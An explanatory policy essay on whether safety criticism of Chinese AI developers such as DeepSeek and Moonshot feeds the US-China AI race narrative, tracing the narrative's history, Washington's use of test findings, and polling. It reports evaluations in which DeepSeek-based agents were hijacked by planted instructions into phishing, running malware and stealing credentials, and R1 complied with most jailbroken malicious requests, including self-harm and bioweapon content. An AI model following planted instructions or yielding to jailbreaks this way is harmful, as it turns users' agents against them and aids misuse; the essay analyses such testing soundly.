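# Whether criticizing Chinese AI developers feeds the US–China race narrative

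## The race narrative and the complaint against criticizing Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, Alibaba and other companies in mainland China build general-purpose AI models. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. Safety researchers abroad test these models and sometimes make safety criticisms, which are public statements that a developer's models or practices carry an unacceptable risk of misuse, accident or loss of control. Such criticism is routine for American developers, but when it concerns a Chinese developer, it becomes part of a political argument in which many American officials and executives hold that the United States is racing China to decisive superiority in AI and has to win.

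That creates a problem for people who want AI development slowed, or governed jointly by the two countries. A finding against a Chinese company may give advocates of racing another reason to race. The opposing worry is that silence would be a double standard, excusing Chinese developers for conduct that would be criticized in a Californian company. Silence would also leave the subject to people who treat Chinese AI chiefly as a threat from a rival state. How much the first worry should count depends on what the race narrative is, who has used it, and whether China is in fact racing.

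### What the narrative claims

The race narrative holds that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI superiority first, and that the United States must win. In its strong form, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or beats people at most cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the heads of two leading American laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both link the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

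Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use proponents' own writings to reconstruct the argument for why winning the AI race would matter so much, which they call the dominance doctrine. In this account, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good one's current systems are, so the leader pulls away, and a lead of a few months can become permanent. The leader uses that lead to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence. It can then disarm every rival with little loss to itself, which AI strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. This reasoning depends on whoever builds such systems being able to keep control of them, which many safety researchers doubt.

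A weaker form of the narrative has no finish line. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, several officials in the second Trump administration reject the idea that AGI is close. For David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." The two forms support opposite policies on chips. People who believe in an AGI finish line want to deny China advanced processors, while Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Either camp could use a finding that a Chinese model is unsafe, the first to argue for cutting off the developer's hardware and the second to argue that third countries should buy American technology.

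### How it grew, and what people used it for

In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles and technology companies noticed at once. The fullest account of what followed is in Transformer. Its writer also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 working paper on how technology companies have used the race narrative, and so chose the episodes with a thesis already in mind, though most of them are on the public record.

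The New Yorker reported that as early as 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials came to see the story as a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal and warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. A news photographer's picture of his notes showed that he had also prepared an answer on antitrust, "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

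The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, collected more cases of this sort. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a white paper arguing that antitrust bills then before the House would endanger national security. Former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The argument did not always work. President Biden rejected it outright in his July 2021 order on competition, and Beijing weakened it by bringing its own antitrust cases against Alibaba and Tencent.

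Military contractors used the same alarm about China to sell their products. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Defense Department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It is unclear how much the China argument contributed to this spending, since the Pentagon had other reasons to want AI.

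AI safety and the race narrative are hard to separate in the history of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some of the people who worried most about dangerous AI helped build the policy of outpacing China. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls in 2021, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping ones in October 2022. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, traces part of the groundwork to a handful of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking. (Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines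 of Loving Grace" laid out a version of the strategy, in which an alliance of democracies scales up quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals.

In 2024, opponents of AI safety regulation used the race narrative to argue against it. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website against it, with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

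On the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and Amodei took it as a reason to tighten chip controls, as Lawfare reported. Sacks instead thought R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which in Sacks's view had hamstrung American companies. Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China", a remark that Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, took as typical of the mood.

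By May 2025, both parties in Congress described AI as a race with China. At a Senate hearing that month, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China." OpenAI's Sam Altman, who testified, asked for regulation "that does not slow us down." In its comments on the government's planned AI strategy, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times and invoked it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules on training data. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the Pentagon.

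The language has not softened since. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's September 2026 line, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and an August 2026 essay in which Zuckerberg favours steps that speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals.

### Is China racing?

The best-known case against the narrative comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, starts from the observation that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the strong version of the narrative comes almost exclusively from the West and does not match how people in China talk about AI or develop it. He adds that many of its prominent promoters stand to gain from it, through investment,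 lighter regulation or influence, and that the actual race to AGI is between companies that are mostly American. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors."

This is a narrower thesis than the word "fiction" suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI may eventually let a leader lock in its advantage, but he denies that China is currently trying to be that leader. *When the Chips Are Down*, which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, extends the argument to the industry's policy agenda, from export controls to military partnerships to deregulation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, which he wrote with Heeks, emphasizes companies less. It reviews the academic and policy literature and traces the framing mainly to officials and policy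 pundits, who regard AI's military and civilian uses as central to national security and ideological rivalry. Both accounts place the narrative's origin mainly outside China, but they differ on whether lobbying money or strategic fear sustains it. A safety finding might matter a good deal to a frightened official but would hardly matter to a lobbyist with a settled interest.

In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke report that most of the influential policy advisers in Beijing do not expect AGI soon and think current methods are probably inadequate for reaching it. The government's plans aim to spread AI through the economy, and they find no sign of a programme like the Manhattan Project. The article in Transformer adds that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's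 most comprehensive blueprint, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which any serious state push would need.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that Beijing was not running a crash programme at the time. They are weaker evidence of what it wants, because a government chooses which plans to publish. Some of the restraint may also result from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told the same publication that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. If so, part of what looks like a different philosophy could change with the supply of chips.

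There is also contrary evidence, some of it in the sceptics' own writing. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's has called it the company's primary objective. Transformer responds that these companies spend a fraction of what American ones do, contrasting the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison is fair for a start-up like Zhipu but shows little about Alibaba, which can pay for its own data centres. The latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, also includes a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI, which is cautious wording but goes further than the AI+ Initiative did.

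*AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), a set of conference slides on racing and cooperating, opens with two quotations, one of which states the Chinese aim "to build China's first-mover advantage" in AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo, and offered partnership through a new world AI organization. This offer of cooperation was also a bid for customers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as spending that week arguing over whose models other countries should use.

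On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety people write, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accused the community of wrongly predicting that "the ccp is scared of AI" and of refusing to update. A reader replied that part of the post was observation and part was the author's own belief. The same caution applies to confident statements in the other direction.

Some writers accept that there is a contest but dispute its implications. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, says in a piece for the Lowy Institute that he doubts only that superintelligence would give one side a decisive strategic advantage. If American laboratories reach it, he thinks Chinese ones will probably follow closely, and he sees no race with a clear end point. He prefers to say that both countries need to "win the AI future." The Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*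 accepts that there is a race. It puts the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, worth one or two years, and treats the cost of safety rules as far too small to erase that lead. Even a Chinese engineer's rebuttal of Amodei's case for chip controls, published in English as *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, describes DeepSeek's breakthrough as "the inevitable next step in the AI race." Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also concede that rivalry between the two countries in AI is inevitable for now.

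On the public evidence, a Chinese state sprint to superintelligence seems to be a "fiction", but the rivalry as a whole does not. The rivalry does not imply that it must be won no matter what, and that is the idea safety advocates have reason to fear reinforcing.

### Talk of a race and a race

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, and asks what the research community should do about both. An actual race gives developers a motive to cut corners on safety and governance and makes conflict between states more likely. Talk of a race can do harm even if there isn't one. People can use it to argue against a bill like SB 1047 whether or not China is racing, and it leads each side to distrust the other. The paper also acknowledges that real shifts in strategy lay behind the talk, including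 China's announcement of its own ambitions.

Talking about a race can also help produce one. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. They add that Washington's conduct is inconsistent, since a government set on racing would hardly have let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China, even with conditions attached.

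A published test result can add to talk of a race, but it can do little to a race that chips, capital and military planning already drive. One more critical report would therefore do little extra harm if the race is already on. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that it is not, such talk is more dangerous because it might help start one. The people most convinced that the race is a fiction therefore have the most reason to be careful how they talk about Chinese developers.

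### The complaint in four premises

The complaint against criticizing Chinese developers is a reconstruction. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Rendall aim their objections at companies, lobbyists and officials, not at people who test Chinese models. The forum posts that come nearest object to loose or conflict-minded talk about "China" rather than to safety findings. Assembled from this writing, the argument needs four premises:

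1. National-security voices (officials, legislators, think tanks and companies that treat Chinese AI chiefly as a threat from a rival state) take up safety criticism of Chinese developers.
2. Their uptake of it strengthens the case for racing.
3. The criticism weakens support for cooperation on the Chinese side.
4. It changes what Chinese developers do too little to be worth these costs.

The history of the narrative gives only indirect support to the claim about uptake. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. But from Zuckerberg's testimony to the campaign against SB 1047, people invoked Chinese strength. David Sacks and Amodei also cited how good R1 was when they reacted to its release. Since the narrative has succeeded without safety findings, it would probably continue without them.

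However, a report of weak safeguards in a Chinese model directly supports one argument against slowing down, whereas a high benchmark score does not. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe American companies arguing that any slowdown is too risky because the alternative is a disaster from unsafe Chinese AGI. They write that policymakers, meanwhile, hear that China has little intention to regulate and hardly discusses the risks.

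Hawkish framing presents a fact about Chinese AI mainly as a reason for confrontation, restriction or faster American development, and these policies have different effects. A senator can cite a safety finding to defend export controls without asking for fewer rules on American companies. The finding does the harm that advocates of a slowdown have in mind only when someone uses it to argue for faster development or against regulation in the United States.

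One commenter on *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes much of the racing dynamic to suspicion that others are racing in secret, and favours transparency as a way to ease it. The argument has some merit, but finding that a model answers dangerous questions does not show whether its developer, or the Chinese state, intends to race.

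One anecdote suggests that the race narrative can hinder cooperation. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025 when the White House released its Action Plan, whose opening line describes the United States as being in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told one gathering that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But the participant was reacting to a presidential strategy document, so the anecdote doesn't show whether a technical report on DeepSeek's safeguards would have any similar effect.

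The last premise compares the political cost of criticism with only one benefit, a change in the developer's behavior. Criticism that doesn't change a Chinese developer's habits might still warn companies abroad that build on its open-weight models, or regulators who have to decide what to do about those models. Anyone who makes the complaint has to weigh these benefits against the political cost too.

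### Independent researchers, rival companies and governments

The complaint also applies unevenly, because the critics have different aims. When Amodei cites DeepSeek as a reason for tighter chip controls, he is asking for a change in US policy, so telling him that hawks might use his criticism would not give him a reason to withhold it. OpenAI's comments to the White House contrast "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Its criticism may be accurate, but readers have reason to check it because OpenAI competes with the developers it describes.

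Governments are in a similar position. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the US Department of Commerce, evaluates Chinese models for the same government that wrote the Action Plan. The administration that criticizes these models is also the most likely to use the criticism, and listeners in Beijing will probably hear it as coming from a rival state.

Among the critics, independent researchers are the ones for whom feeding the race narrative would be an unwanted side effect. A writer for the China Media Project, which follows Chinese media and politics, asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI trails on a basic safety matter, and wants Beijing's talk of AI governance measured against what outsiders can observe. The writer also faults Washington, noting that the United States has little or no AI regulation. Povolny reported in early 2025 that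 DeepSeek's R1 refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, and in the same article that Google's Gemini listed Xi's human rights abuses but declined similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu. Both writers made their criticism without relying on the race narrative, but a legislator can still quote only what they said about China.

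## How safety findings about Chinese models are used in Washington

Legislators use outside safety findings about Chinese developers. In August 2025, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about security risks in DeepSeek's models, and the letter's footnotes show where they got most of their charges (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The senators relied on a Wall Street Journal article for their evidence about R1's safeguards. Its reporter had got R1 to write text for a social media campaign encouraging self-harm among teenage girls, and to give instructions for a bioweapon attack. The senators also cited the article for the claim that R1 produces harmful content more often than comparable American models, and they thought DeepSeek had probably released the model without comprehensive safety tests. Their other technical source was the security company Wiz, whose researchers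 had found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million log lines, including chat histories and secret keys. The most serious charge, that DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations, isn't a safety finding and came from US officials through press reports.

The senators then made four requests, which were only loosely related to the safety evidence. They wanted Lutnick to report on American data reaching servers in China, on data passed to the Chinese military or to surveillance companies, and on whether Chinese developers had obtained restricted chips or broken the terms of use of American models. They also asked how he would use CAISI to investigate potential harm to Americans from applications built on Chinese open-weight models. Only this last request could cover self-harm or bioweapon instructions, and it doesn't mention either. The senators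 had in mind the precedent of Huawei, whose equipment Congress paid billions to remove from American networks.

The senators used safety findings to support a hawkish case that was mostly about espionage. They praised the administration for its emphasis on winning the AI competition, but they asked for an investigation, not for faster development or fewer rules at home. Someone who wants AI slowed down would have little reason to object to the requests themselves.

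### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Two months later the government published tests of its own. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other federal agencies.

DeepSeek's models performed poorly in the security tests. CAISI tested them for agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. CAISI also measured how often models complied with overtly malicious requests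 when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These are real safety criticisms, and anyone building on DeepSeek's models would want to know them. But CAISI published them in the same report as other kinds of findings. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and downloads of them had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Someone worried about misuse needs the jailbreaking figure but not the price comparison. Because the report combines all these findings, it reads naturally as a scorecard between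 two countries.

Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that the weakness was more than technical and showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." Within three sentences, he moved from a claim about performance to one about danger, and from one Chinese company to foreign AI in general. He concluded that people should use American products, which is the weaker form of the race narrative.

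CAISI had been more careful than Lutnick. It had written that including models in its tests did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known methodological limitations. MeriTalk, a publication that covers government technology, quoted these disclaimers alongside Lutnick's statement. The "American AI" in that statement was four models from two companies, and MeriTalk pointed out that they did not include xAI's Grok, which had a record of producing misinformation and hateful language.

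The administration had already declared a race when it ordered these tests as part of it. They are therefore not a model case of hawks later taking up a safety finding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI's own description of its task includes assessing "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement appears on the page where CAISI announced the results.

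### The later evaluations

CAISI's next report, published in December 2025, was plainer. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American ones. On agentic cyber and software tasks, it trailed even older models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI also found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7% in English, and that a month after release it had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same point. Lutnick issued no statement this time, and CAISI did not test for hijacking or jailbreaking.

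CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, a figure that is easy to quote. The estimate uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, so a model solves a task half the time when the task's difficulty equals the model's capability. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks and drew trend lines through the best models of each country. DeepSeek V4 scored level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

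DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. They differ from CAISI's because the two used different tests. On three mathematics benchmarks, V4 was within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. But V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's unpublished software benchmark, and 32% to 71% on a set of hard cybersecurity puzzles. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which is a reason to trust its figure over DeepSeek's. It also found V4 cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. That result did not help the White House's case, so reporting it is evidence of CAISI's honesty.

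The V4 evaluation again had no section on safeguards and no quotation from a minister. Both it and the K2 report mainly measure how far behind China is, and strictly speaking neither is safety criticism.

The third model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, drew more attention. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In the assessment, K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws, ahead of the 24% scored by Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models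 achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes noted several limits to their assessment. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had restricted them to a small selection of tests, and the simulated network had no active defenders. They had also switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure maximum ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. This is the only real safety criticism in the document, and it mattered because K3's weights were due to be released openly. However, the tests don't show how the public versions of the American models would have compared. UK AISI's website summarizes the assessment as a finding that K3 trails the leading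 American models.

Within two days, David Sacks, whom press reports still described as Trump's AI adviser, cited the assessment on X in support of Lutnick, who had already cited it. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* ("The Kimi panic must stop", 2026), Sacks wrote that American frontier models remained ahead and that the gap was even wider if one counted models the laboratories had not released. He credited the president's light-touch approach to regulation and said the United States would keep winning as long as it did not sabotage itself with unnecessary rules. The institutes' page presents the lag without mentioning either man, dominance or regulation.

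This case should worry advocates of a slowdown the most, because an official used a government safety institute's work to argue against safety rules in the United States. But Sacks used the finding about the capability gap, along with arguments about K3's running costs and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. His argument, as InternetUA reported it, did not mention K3's weak safeguards.

The gap is also an odd thing to boast about, because K3 was behind at breaking into computers. A model that can't take over its target is, in that one respect, less dangerous than one that succeeds half the time. Other readers were alarmed by the same tests. TechInformed led with the fact that an openly available model had completed a simulated network attack at all.

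### Whether a measured lag calms the race narrative

A Chinese lag should ease fears about the race, and Sacks did tell people to stop panicking. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind, the United States can spend a few weeks testing each model before release and still keep its lead, which is roughly the Astral Codex Ten argument about how much safety rules would slow American developers.

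Sacks had also warned about American regulation six days before the assessment came out, when K3 looked nearly equal to American models. The model had topped coding leaderboards within a day of its release, and Sacks said that this was "how you lose the AI race," as Constantin reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (2026). After the assessment showed that K3 was behind, he argued that regulation would throw away the lead.

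Trump had also used a lead over China as an argument a few weeks earlier. He was due to sign an order that included a voluntary programme for testing powerful new models before release, but cancelled hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China," he explained, and he didn't want to do anything that might get in the way of that lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The argument delayed and weakened the programme but did not stop it. Two weeks later he issued a slimmer version, with testing thirty days before release instead of ninety.

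Chinese success works at least as well for this purpose. When K3 appeared, Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* reported a Bloomberg columnist's view that China's advances could be a "gift" to American AI companies because they strengthen the companies' case against regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, made a similar complaint in *On Kimi K3*. He thinks many people who announce that Chinese models have caught up are working towards an argument against all AI regulation. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind the best closed models, and at least four.

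A finding that China is behind therefore seems to change the mood in Washington more than the policy. It somewhat weakens the claim that there is no time for safety, and advocates of regulation can cite CAISI's eight-month figure as easily as Sacks can, but relying on it is risky because the gap can change. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported a separate UK AISI analysis showing that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in cyber capability during 2026. If the argument for testing models is that America has eight months to spare, every good Chinese release weakens it. The safeguards findings don't have this problem, because a model that complies with 94% of malicious requests is a hazard whether its developer is ahead or behind.

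### Whether officials would have said it anyway

The cases show that officials use findings about Chinese models. They don't show that the findings made any difference to what officials wanted.

Much of the rhetoric about a race with China predates CAISI's tests of Chinese models. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". CAISI's first evaluation of a Chinese model came eight months later. Transformer, which describes the advertisement, also quotes an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that opposes AI safety regulation and calls a Chinese victory the single greatest risk of AI.

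The harshest threats of July 2026 also had grounds that did not depend on findings about safeguards. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", along with additions to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the foreign firms named on it. He accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Thorbecke reports in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI* that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made the same accusation.

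K3's first week, from 16 to 23 July, comes closest to testing how people respond to a prominent Chinese model when there is no government assessment of it. Constantin recounts that, in response to K3, Sacks had already blamed regulation, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla had blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had questioned the trillion dollars of American spending on AI. When the assessment arrived, Sacks changed his account of the facts but kept his conclusion.

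One week and one official are too little evidence to settle the matter. The findings may influence people who haven't made up their minds, such as a legislator deciding how to vote or a foreign ministry choosing a supplier, whose thinking leaves less of a public record than Sacks's does. An official who can cite 19 benchmarks is also more persuasive than one who can cite only a feeling about China, and the senators needed specific facts to ask for an investigation. The findings had some effect, but the public record gives little reason to think they did much to strengthen the case for racing.

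These cases also differ from the complaint in that none of the findings came from independent safety researchers. They came from government testers, a newspaper reporter and a security company, and some of the most prominent criticism of DeepSeek has come from Amodei, who runs a competitor. Still, the senators' letter suggests that independent research could be used in the same way. The senators cited a reporter's experiment and a security firm's blog post because those were at hand, and they would presumably have cited an academic paper just as readily. Independent findings probably add less now that the government's own testing body, CAISI, publishes results, but a legislator who wants an example will still use one.

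### What surveys and experiments show

Safety findings about Chinese models might also affect policy through public opinion, by making voters more willing to give up safety rules to beat China. Researchers could test this by giving Americans the same report of failed safety tests, randomly varying whether the model is described as Chinese or American, and then asking whether American companies need stricter rules. No published experiment appears to have done this.

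The closest study is a survey experiment from around 2018, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and quoted a National Security Council official. The other two warned that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. One quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all humanity. Respondents then said how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China, after being told a downside of each.

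Most of the messages had little effect. The nationalist article had no clear effect on either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but Hawking's, which raised the same risk of war, did not, and one positive result out of six may be partly due to chance. Many people also saw no conflict between the two policies (the correlation between the answers was −0.05). The experiment is some evidence that race talk doesn't easily change opinions, although it is old and asked about military spending, not regulation.

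A poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, suggests a larger effect. The group asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The second time, 33%, still a minority, preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group reports this as a 14% increase, presumably meaning percentage points. The poll apparently had no comparison group that answered twice without the prompt, and people who have just heard about a threat can guess which answer the pollster expects.

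Polls that ask people to choose between AI safety and staying ahead of China tend to find more support for safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority wanted stricter AI rules even if the lead might go to China. A year earlier, a survey by the same firm found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress, so voters want both safety and the lead but put safety first when they have to choose. In 2024, TIME reported an AI Policy Institute poll in which 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to enforce safety restrictions on everyone, while 23% preferred to race ahead of China. The institute campaigns for caution, and the results of such polls depend heavily on how the pollster describes the alternatives. Still, advocates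 of regulation don't have to avoid mentioning China to win a majority of voters.

Security language may change who supports oversight. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that support for eight versions of federal oversight ranged from 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation to 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models. The questions differed in more than wording, so we can't attribute the gap to the security framing. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing (65% to 56%), while Democrats were slightly more likely to support mandatory standards. Presenting a finding as a national-security matter might therefore win some Republicans over to testing, which is not the effect we would expect from the complaint.

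Fear of China doesn't seem to be linked to opposition to oversight either. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at six out of ten or higher, and 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable systems that high. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found in the same survey that people more worried about China were no more likely to say that oversight was unnecessary. They were somewhat more likely to trust the US government or private companies to run advanced AI, but their worry was not significantly correlated with support for a multinational partnership. These correlations can't show how new bad news about a Chinese model would affect people's views.

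Findings about Chinese models may not reach most people. By June 2026 CAISI had published three evaluations that put Chinese models behind American ones. That month Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, with a third unsure. If safety findings feed the race narrative, they probably do so among officials, lobbyists and legislators, who read the reports or the press releases.

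In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated AI, nothing would make China do the same. A report of poor safeguards in a Chinese model could easily strengthen that fear. Most of these men also supported a binding international agreement.

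## Whether unsafe Chinese developers are a reason to race or to reach an agreement

Someone can distrust China and still want an agreement with it. A report that a Chinese developer is careless might persuade a reader that America can't safely slow down while such companies carry on, or that both countries need rules that cover those companies. The report alone doesn't show which policy is better. Racing makes sense only if China would carry on whatever America did and America would use its lead to make AI safer. For an agreement to make sense, both countries must face the same danger, and each must be able to check that the other complies.

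The objection to criticizing Chinese developers assumes that citing safety findings in Washington strengthens the case for racing. Citing them may make the case more persuasive, but the findings support racing only if those further premises are true. An advocate of a slowdown who thinks the premises are false can say so to the senator or lobbyist who cites a finding.

The case for racing also depends on what the developer is careless about. The clearest findings so far, on jailbreaking and cyberattacks, concern misuse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, criminals anywhere can run it, even if American laboratories have better models. An American lead might help indirectly, through better defences or, if the lead rests on chip controls, by limiting what the next Chinese model can do. But jailbreaking tests are weak evidence about the dangers that racing is mainly meant to prevent,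 which are that a Chinese developer reaches far more powerful AI first and loses control of it, or that Beijing uses it to dominate everyone else.

### The case for staying ahead

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued that if America and China are level at every stage, neither will stop, because the technology is worth too much to them economically and militarily. America would then have to worry both that what China builds isn't safe and that China will dominate the technology. With a two-year lead, he said, America could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead.

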